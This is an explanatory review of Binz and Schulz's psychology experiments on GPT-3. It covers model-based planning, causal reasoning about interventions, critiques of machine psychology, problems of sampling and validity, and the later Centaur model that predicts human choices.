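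On the original task, the latent-state player behaved very much like a model-based one. The reward-as-cue player showed the model-based pattern only weakly, because it had to learn its rule from rewards, and a single reward is weak evidence of which place is better. GPT-3 could have taken the rule from the planets' names instead, so this result is less reason to rule out the shortcut in its case. Akam and colleagues think such shortcuts are unlikely to explain most human results, since people usually know how the task works and play only about 200 rounds.

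An ordinary model-free learner can also show a trace of the model-based pattern, though it was very small in simulations of the original task. GPT-3's results are therefore fairly good evidence that it did more than repeat rewarded choices, but weaker evidence that it planned.

Better tests can tell a reward-as-cue player from a model-based one. One is to analyze the effect of earlier rounds, which influence a model-based player but not a reward-as-cue player, who responds only to the last round. Binz and Schulz report only the effect of the previous round. Another test is to reverse the transitions partway through, so that each action usually leads where the other one used to. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task of this kind, in which a fixed link between the place of reward and the next action stops working but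 a planner can adapt. With a language model, one could also give the ships names that don't match the planets.

The number of treasures a player finds doesn't show whether it plans ahead. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-free player earned a reward in 55.8% of rounds and the best model-based player in 55.7%, compared with 50% for choosing at random throughout. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no gain from planning in its simulations of this task, so the task gives players no incentive to plan.

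### Later models, from the outside and the inside

CogBench measures model-based behaviour by how much a reward's effect on repeating a choice depends on whether the landing was common or rare. Among the well-known models tested, the proprietary ones that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored well above people. Models with more parameters tended to score higher.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested two added prompt instructions on five models. Telling the models to break the problem into steps raised the measure by about 65% on average, and telling them to first step back and identify the relevant principles raised it by about 119%. These prompts may well have encouraged planning, but a model that consistently named the planet with the latest treasure would also score above people, whose model-free habits lower their scores. GPT-4's result is consistent with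 both explanations.

Researchers can also look for learning signals inside a model whose internal activity is accessible. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B. They looked for the error signal used in temporal-difference learning, a method that updates an estimate whenever the next step turns out better or worse than expected:

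error = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the estimated value of the choice just made, V(next) is the value of the best choice available next, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. If γ is 1 and a choice estimated at 0.5 leads to a state worth 0.9 with no immediate reward, the error is 0.4 and the estimate for that choice goes up. The researchers used a form of this method called Q-learning, which is model-free, meaning that it stores how good each action is in each situation but not where the action leads.

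Llama played a small game in which each round had two left-or-right choices and a reward only at the end. The larger model often found the best route, while the version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. To examine the larger model's activity, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express the activity as a set of more separate features. One feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the error signal of a Q-learning program fitted to Llama's choices. Switching this feature off made Llama play worse and less like the program. Switching off a feature in the same layer that was unrelated to the error did not make its play less like the program.

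The intervention makes this stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but it doesn't contradict the result for GPT-3. The models were different, and every choice in this game led where it was supposed to, so there were no rare landings to separate model-based from model-free choices. For this game, Demircan and colleagues compared Q-learning with a version that considers only immediate rewards and with a habit of repeating past actions, but not with a planner. They also found similar error signals when Llama predicted steps through a network without rewards. Such signals can help to build a map of what tends to follow what. A language model could use model-free signals and still plan, as people seem to do.

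### Seeing and doing

The last experiment in the study tests causal reasoning. A barometer reading helps predict the weather, but not if you moved the needle by hand. This is the difference between observing that a variable has a value and intervening to set it to that value. Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses an intervention mathematically by fixing the variable and deleting all arrows that lead into it in a causal diagram.

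Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer showed in 2005 that people take this difference into account. Binz and Schulz adapted their test to a story about wine casks. The prompt lists 20 casks and states whether each contains the substances A, B and C. It then states either that A causes both B and C (the common-cause version) or that B causes A and A causes C (the chain version). The prompt then describes 20 new casks and asks how many will contain C. In some prompts B has been observed, and in others someone has added it by hand.

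Some invented numbers show what the right answers look like. Let A be present in half of all casks, and let each effect be present with probability 0.8 if its cause is present and 0.2 if it isn't. Under the common cause, finding B makes A more likely, which in turn makes C more likely:

P(A, given B) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

P(C, given B) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

That gives 13.6 casks out of 20. If someone adds B by hand, its presence isn't evidence of whether A is present, so the probability of C stays at 0.5 and the answer is 10 casks. In the chain, adding B produces A, which produces C, so the answer is 13.6 whether B was found or added.

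| Substance B in the 20 new casks | Casks with C, common cause | Casks with C, chain |
|---|---|---|
| Found to be present | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Found to be absent | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Added by hand | 10 | 13.6 |
| Kept out by hand | 10 | 6.4 |

The two structures predict the same pattern of substances in casks that nobody has touched. A player therefore can't tell from the list of 20 casks which structure is right, and must use the stated causes to answer the questions about interventions.

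GPT-3 gave exactly the same answers under the common cause and the chain, although the correct answers for interventions differed. Under the common cause, its predictions for interventions were correct, and it rightly predicted more casks with C when B was found to be present. Its one mistake there was that it did not lower its prediction when B was found to be absent. Binz and Schulz infer that GPT-3 did not use the causal information, and that its correct answers under the common cause were probably accidental. If they had tested only the common cause, they might have reported that GPT-3 could mostly distinguish observations from interventions.

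The comparison is well designed, but the article reports only one wording of the prompt for this experiment, whereas it reports variations for the gambles, the horizon task and the two-step task. GPT-3 had failed the gambles with two of twelve wordings, so one wording is weak evidence that it "fails miserably" at causal reasoning. Anyone could avoid its mistake about casks without B by counting how often C occurs in the listed casks that lack B. The mistake therefore isn't really a causal one, and it suggests that GPT-3 also had trouble using the list.

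### Can a reader learn to experiment?

Binz and Schulz attribute both this failure and the lack of directed exploration to how language models learn. People ask questions and act on their surroundings, while GPT-3 only took in text. Citing Pearl, they say that learning about interventions from passive data is "hard to impossible". They advise researchers to let agents interact with the world instead of only scaling up passive training. They also expected conversations with users to become training data for later models.

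The explanation doesn't quite fit the wine cask experiment. The prompt stated the causes, so GPT-3 did not have to discover them. It had to apply a rule, found in textbooks, about what follows from them.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) also reply directly to the general claim about passive training. They point out that passive data need not be purely observational, because a paper about an experiment describes interventions even if the reader carried out none of them. A learner might therefore pick up from such records a general strategy of experimenting first and then using the results, and apply it to something new.

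To test this, the researchers trained a program to imitate an expert in an environment with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from episode to episode. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the result, and then chose the best intervention for raising a particular variable. D never influenced E in the training examples, even indirectly, but it was an important influence on E in the test, and the program had to run its own experiments to find this out. The program scored close to the best possible, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple heuristics or rules based on correlations.

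The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, one property of objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change an object's features to find out which property mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, and the model then had to solve a case where the answer was the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

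These results are stronger evidence that learning causal strategies from passive training is possible than that it is easy. The causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, there were few possible experiments, and the program learned from expert demonstrations that included interventions. The researchers also selected Chinchilla's examples for how well they worked on the two familiar properties. Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive training is as good as active training, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies. Binz and Schulz's advice therefore still holds, though their explanation looks too strong. The studies also test different things, since Chinchilla could run experiments and had worked examples, while GPT-3 could not run experiments and had no examples.

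### Causal judgements in later models

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four later models with 48 people on a different causal structure, in which two independent causes have the same effect. In one story, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Participants learned some of the facts and rated from 0 to 100 how likely another was.

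This structure has a consequence called explaining away. Suppose each cause is independently present half the time, and the effect occurs exactly when at least one of them is present. Seeing the effect raises the probability of the first cause from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning that the second cause is present lowers it back to 1/2, because the second cause is enough to explain the effect. Someone who merely associates things that go together would instead raise the probability of the first cause after learning that the second is present.

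People judge one cause of an effect less likely once they learn that another is present, but they lower their estimate too little. This adjustment, called explaining away, was strongest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro adjusted in the opposite direction, treating one cause as evidence for the other. Researchers also fitted a standard probabilistic model of the causes to each participant's answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus followed it more closely than people did, with correlations of about 0.88 and 0.89, against 0.78.

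Dettki and colleagues found that the language models relied more than people did on prior knowledge of the stories' subjects. Their answers also implied a much larger difference in strength between the two causes than people's answers did, although the instructions gave no reason for one. The answer format may explain part of the gap between people and models, since people used a slider that started at 50, which could have drawn their ratings towards the middle.

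Dettki (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, extended the comparison to more than 20 models and found that most did not share the human biases of explaining away too weakly and treating independent causes as connected. They also followed the stated rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. Step-by-step reasoning made many of the models more robust to irrelevant text and to abstract versions of the stories.

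Following the rules strictly isn't always better, because a real town may have high socio-economic mobility for a reason the story leaves out, and a good forecaster would allow for that. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025), a related study, notes that its prompts do not tell the models whether to consider unmentioned causes, so an answer that allows for them isn't necessarily a mistake. It also leaves structures other than two causes with one effect to future work, including the common cause and the chain from the wine casks. All eleven questions in the 2025 comparison with people concern observations, so a model could answer every one correctly without knowing the difference between finding a substance in a cask and putting it there.

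## How the study was received and what research it led to

PNAS published two responses to the study in 2023, a commentary and a letter. In the commentary, Shiffrin and Mitchell agreed that accuracy on benchmarks can mislead, because many popular benchmarks contain accidental patterns that let a program answer correctly for the wrong reasons. They called the study an "admirable first step" towards showing what psychology experiments could add. They mainly regretted that Binz and Schulz had not been able to explain why GPT-3 succeeded on some tasks and failed on others. They thought this understandable, since psychologists have run such experiments on people for more than a century and still have much to learn.

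That criticism fits the vignettes and the wine-cask task. It is slightly unfair to the horizon task, where the regressions partly explain how GPT-3 could beat people without exploring.

Shiffrin and Mitchell also doubted that GPT-3 reasons as people do. They argued that someone with time and motivation might solve Wason's card problem by imagining what each card could reveal, which takes working memory that GPT-3 doesn't have. They did allow for a looser resemblance, in that perhaps both exploit correlations in what they have taken in, whether vast numbers of experiences or vast amounts of text. The argument about working memory applies to models that answer at once, but is much weaker for thinking models, whose written steps partly serve as working memory.

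In October 2023, Stella, Hills and Kenett published a letter titled *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models needs to extend beyond human biases*. They credited the study with having "propelled the adoption of psychological frameworks" for testing language models, then took up a doubt that Binz and Schulz had raised themselves. GPT-3 may show human-like biases because it handles problems somewhat as people do, or because it repeats what people have written. There is good reason to agree that the method needs to extend beyond human biases, because both explanations predict them, so finding such a bias can't show which explanation is right.

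The German science news service idw carried a press release that included Binz and Schulz's guess that future models could learn from conversations with users and so come closer to human-like intelligence.

### The case for testing behaviour

Binz and Schulz use the horse Clever Hans to argue for experiments. Fluent text can make a language model at least as easy to overrate as Hans was, and systematic tests like Pfungst's are the way to correct this.

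In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) named this kind of research and defended it more fully. Binz and Schulz are among the eight authors, so the paper isn't an independent assessment of their approach. The main alternative is to examine the numbers and activity inside a network. Hagendorff and colleagues also value that work, but they point out that users encounter a model's behaviour, which is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about its internal workings. Many interesting behaviours also appear only in very large models, and behavioural tests are as easy to run on those as on small ones. Outsiders can also run these tests on models whose workings a company keeps secret.

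Such experiments can still mislead in two ways. Something other than the ability being tested may produce the expected behaviour, which is why psychologists put so much work into controls. A model may also have the ability but fail to show it, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get an easy sum wrong.

Hagendorff and colleagues accept that questionnaires about personality or morality give unreliable results with language models, because the answers depend so much on the prompt. They also complain that many studies copy prompts from psychology papers unchanged. They advise researchers to give old tasks new wording and characters, test many versions and shuffle the order of the answers, since models can be biased towards whatever comes last in a prompt. Binz and Schulz's twelve vignettes mostly fall short of this advice, though their task-based experiments come much closer to following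 it.

### Does the test still measure the same thing?

Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave the opposing view in MIT Technology Review's 2023 article *Large language models aren't people*, saying that tests designed for people "rely on many assumptions" that language models may not meet.

Lin (2025) develops this objection in detail in *From Prompts to Constructs* and names Binz and Schulz's study among those it applies to. Psychologists validate a way of interpreting a test's scores for a certain kind of test-taker, and a new kind of test-taker can change what the scores mean. On one account that Lin uses, a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has that attribute and differences in it cause differences in the score. A steady reading can still be wrong, as when a clinical thermometer in boiling water shows the top of its scale. Lin uses the term "measurement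 phantom" for a regularity in a model's answers that researchers mistake for a psychological trait.

Llama 2 70B, for example, did better than both people and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing social blunders, although it did poorly on most related tasks. It was biased towards answering that the characters didn't know something, which was usually right. When the researchers added stories in which a character did know, Llama failed to adjust. Lin takes this as a case of a model scoring well without having the ability being tested, and also brings up Clever Hans, this time as a warning about the tests.

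Lin also describes an experiment in which the researchers meant to change only a product's price. When the prompt gave the price as 8 dollars instead of 5, the model seemed to respond as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. As a result, simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price went up. Binz and Schulz's switch from a casino to investment funds has the same weakness, since a story about funds may do much more than raise the stakes.

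How much of this counts against the study depends on the claim. Lin's objection is strongest for traits such as anxiety, which in people presupposes a body and a lasting self. Directed exploration presupposes far less, because the horizon task defines it by choices. Any player that picks the less familiar machine more often when the game is longer is exploring in that sense. The objection is stronger again when Binz and Schulz call GPT-3 "risk-averse" or its approach "deliberate".

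A model's failures also need careful interpretation. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work showing that the incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. In one example from Lin, GPT-4 gave no definite answer when asked directly whether a character knew something, but it could answer when asked whether the character more likely knew it or didn't. GPT-3's failure with the wine casks, which was tested in only one wording, might be partly due to such demands.

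### Results that expire

*GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024), a review of research that treats language models as objects of psychology, raises a problem that better test design can't solve. Companies own the most studied models and can change or withdraw them at any time, as OpenAI did with the one in this study. A company may release a new version that behaves differently before a journal has finished reviewing a paper on the old one. Ong asks whether a science should tie its success to commercial products, and suggests moving to open models. Researchers can at least keep a copy of an open model they tested, since anyone can download its weights.

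In such studies, findings that a model can do something should last longer than findings that it can't. If a model trained only on text succeeds at a task, then text is enough to learn it, but Ong argues that a failure doesn't show that text isn't enough, because the next model may succeed.

Binz and Schulz based their advice to let models interact with the world on things that GPT-3 couldn't do. That argument is open to counterexamples such as Lampinen and colleagues' experiments on passive learning. The advice may still be good, but GPT-3's failures couldn't establish it.

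### One participant or many?

Whether GPT-3 counts as one participant or many, which Binz and Schulz left open, affects what their significance tests mean.

GPT-3 played 3,200 games of the horizon task, half with one free choice and half with six:

1,600 × 1 + 1,600 × 6 = 11,200 choices

The reported test compares these with 27,680 choices by people and treats them all as independent. A standard correction for correlation between one person's choices divides the total number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is that correlation. If ten people made 1,120 choices each and ρ were only 0.05, the 11,200 choices would count as about 197 independent ones.

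The correction can't be applied to a single model. The variation among ten people helps estimate how an eleventh would do. GPT-3 played as many games as ten people would, but at temperature 0 its results vary between batches of games only because the slot machines' payoffs differ. The test can therefore support the conclusion that this model, with this prompt, would keep its lead in new games of the same kind, but it can't support conclusions about other models or other prompts.

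*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in another field. Unlike a person in a study, a released model is not drawn from a population. Researchers could in theory train many copies and treat those as the population, but nobody outside the company that made a finished commercial model can do that. Researchers must therefore decide on principled grounds what they want to generalize over.

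Ong criticizes the use of temperature 0, with this study as the example, and recommends raising the temperature and asking repeatedly, because people don't always give the same answer either. Lin warns against analysing a thousand answers to one prompt as a thousand participants, because the answers come from the same parameters and training and so show how much one model varies.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to base their sample size on independent units such as distinct prompts. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) explains why by comparing a prompt to a word list in an old thought experiment about whether people do a task better with nouns or with verbs. Two experimenters each choose a list of words and give it to many participants. One finds a significant advantage for nouns, the other for verbs. Both results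 may be sound for the lists used, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

The horizon task result holds up rather well when counted by prompt wording. GPT-3 beat people in eleven of twelve wordings, which is more convincing than a tiny P value from 38,880 choices, but the twelve are not a random sample of possible prompts.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) took the "many" view in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, where they had models simulate a whole sample of participants. Recent models at the time reproduced the known human results in three experiments, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. The fourth experiment was on the wisdom of crowds, where the average of many guesses is good because people's different errors partly cancel out. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, produced simulated people whose guesses were far too accurate.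 In Lin's reading, they behaved as one body of knowledge rather than a group of people with separate errors. A model can apparently stand in for many people when they would all follow the same social script, but not when their differences matter.

### Parallel work and direct successors

Several groups evidently had the idea of running psychology experiments on language models at about the same time. In July 2022, a month after Binz and Schulz's preprint, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models, like people, reason more accurately about familiar and believable situations than about abstract ones. Aher and colleagues posted their paper in August. Hagendorff and colleagues count Binz and Schulz's study "among the first" to apply research on human biases to language models, which seems about right.

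CogBench is the most direct successor, since Binz and Schulz helped make it and it reuses their tasks. Other large comparisons use the original human experiments. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran many of these experiments on several families of models, in different versions and sizes. On tasks about preferences, larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers.

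This seems to conflict with the observation in *Machine Psychology* that human-like biases have largely disappeared from newer models, but the two findings may concern different tasks. Better models find the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Choosing between a certain 3,000 dollars and a gamble worth 3,200 on average is a matter of preference, with no right answer to find, so more capable models need not stop answering as people do.

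### Centaur

Binz and Schulz soon reversed their approach and used language models to study people. According to *The AI interviewer*, they found that language models trained further on data from experiments could predict human decisions better than classic psychological models. The project grew into Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025).

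Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, containing 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The researchers kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. They trained Centaur to predict the participants' choices but not the surrounding instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

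For the main test, they held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Three further tests used experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialized psychological models |
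|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability of about 64% (a geometric average), compared with 57% for the specialized models. It beat those models in all but one experiment. The specialized models were at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, then predict that person's remaining choices.

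Binz and colleagues also had Centaur do tasks on its own, with its own earlier choices in the prompt instead of a person's. In the horizon task, it earned about as much as people did, an average of 54.1 points against 52.8, and showed a similar level of directed exploration. In the two-step task, some of its runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based and some mixed, as people's do. This variety might be expected, since Centaur was trained on data from 60,000 participants.

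### Prediction without imitation or explanation

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, dispute that Centaur can stand in for human participants. They mainly argue that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose one of two slot machines pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice will be right in most rounds, because people mostly repeat themselves. But if the same program plays the game, it may keep choosing the same machine after the swap.

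When Centaur played this game, it adapted to the swap less clearly than Llama without the extra training, and in some runs it stayed with the same machine throughout. In the horizon task, game length did not affect its choices the way it affects people's, and it did not improve from choice to choice as people do. It also made many more errors than people on a card-sorting test in which participants must notice that the sorting rule has changed. This test was not in its training data.

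The horizon result is the most damaging, because that task was in Centaur's training data and Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with 31 real participants. The result does not necessarily contradict the *Nature* paper, because the two groups measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total earnings and an estimated bonus for information, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine at each point in short and long games. A player who liked unfamiliar machines equally in both kinds of game could have an information bonus as large as a human's and still show no effect of game length. That would not be directed exploration by the standard Binz and Schulz applied to GPT-3.

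Other critics object to treating a model that predicts behaviour as a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behaviour is a sign of matching their cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur can lead to a unified model of behaviour but not to a unified theory of the mind, because it specifies no mechanisms of thought.

Binz and colleagues agree that Centaur has yet to be turned into a theory, and they give one example of how this might be done. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and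 this rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert. A revised rule that weighs both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did (71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better).

The revised rule is a small, readable theory of how people choose, and Centaur helped find it by showing which human choices were predictable. So *Not Even Wrong* is right that Centaur is not itself an explanation, but goes too far in ruling out that it could lead to one. It is hard to judge how much Centaur can help researchers find explanations from one experiment with fewer than 100 participants.
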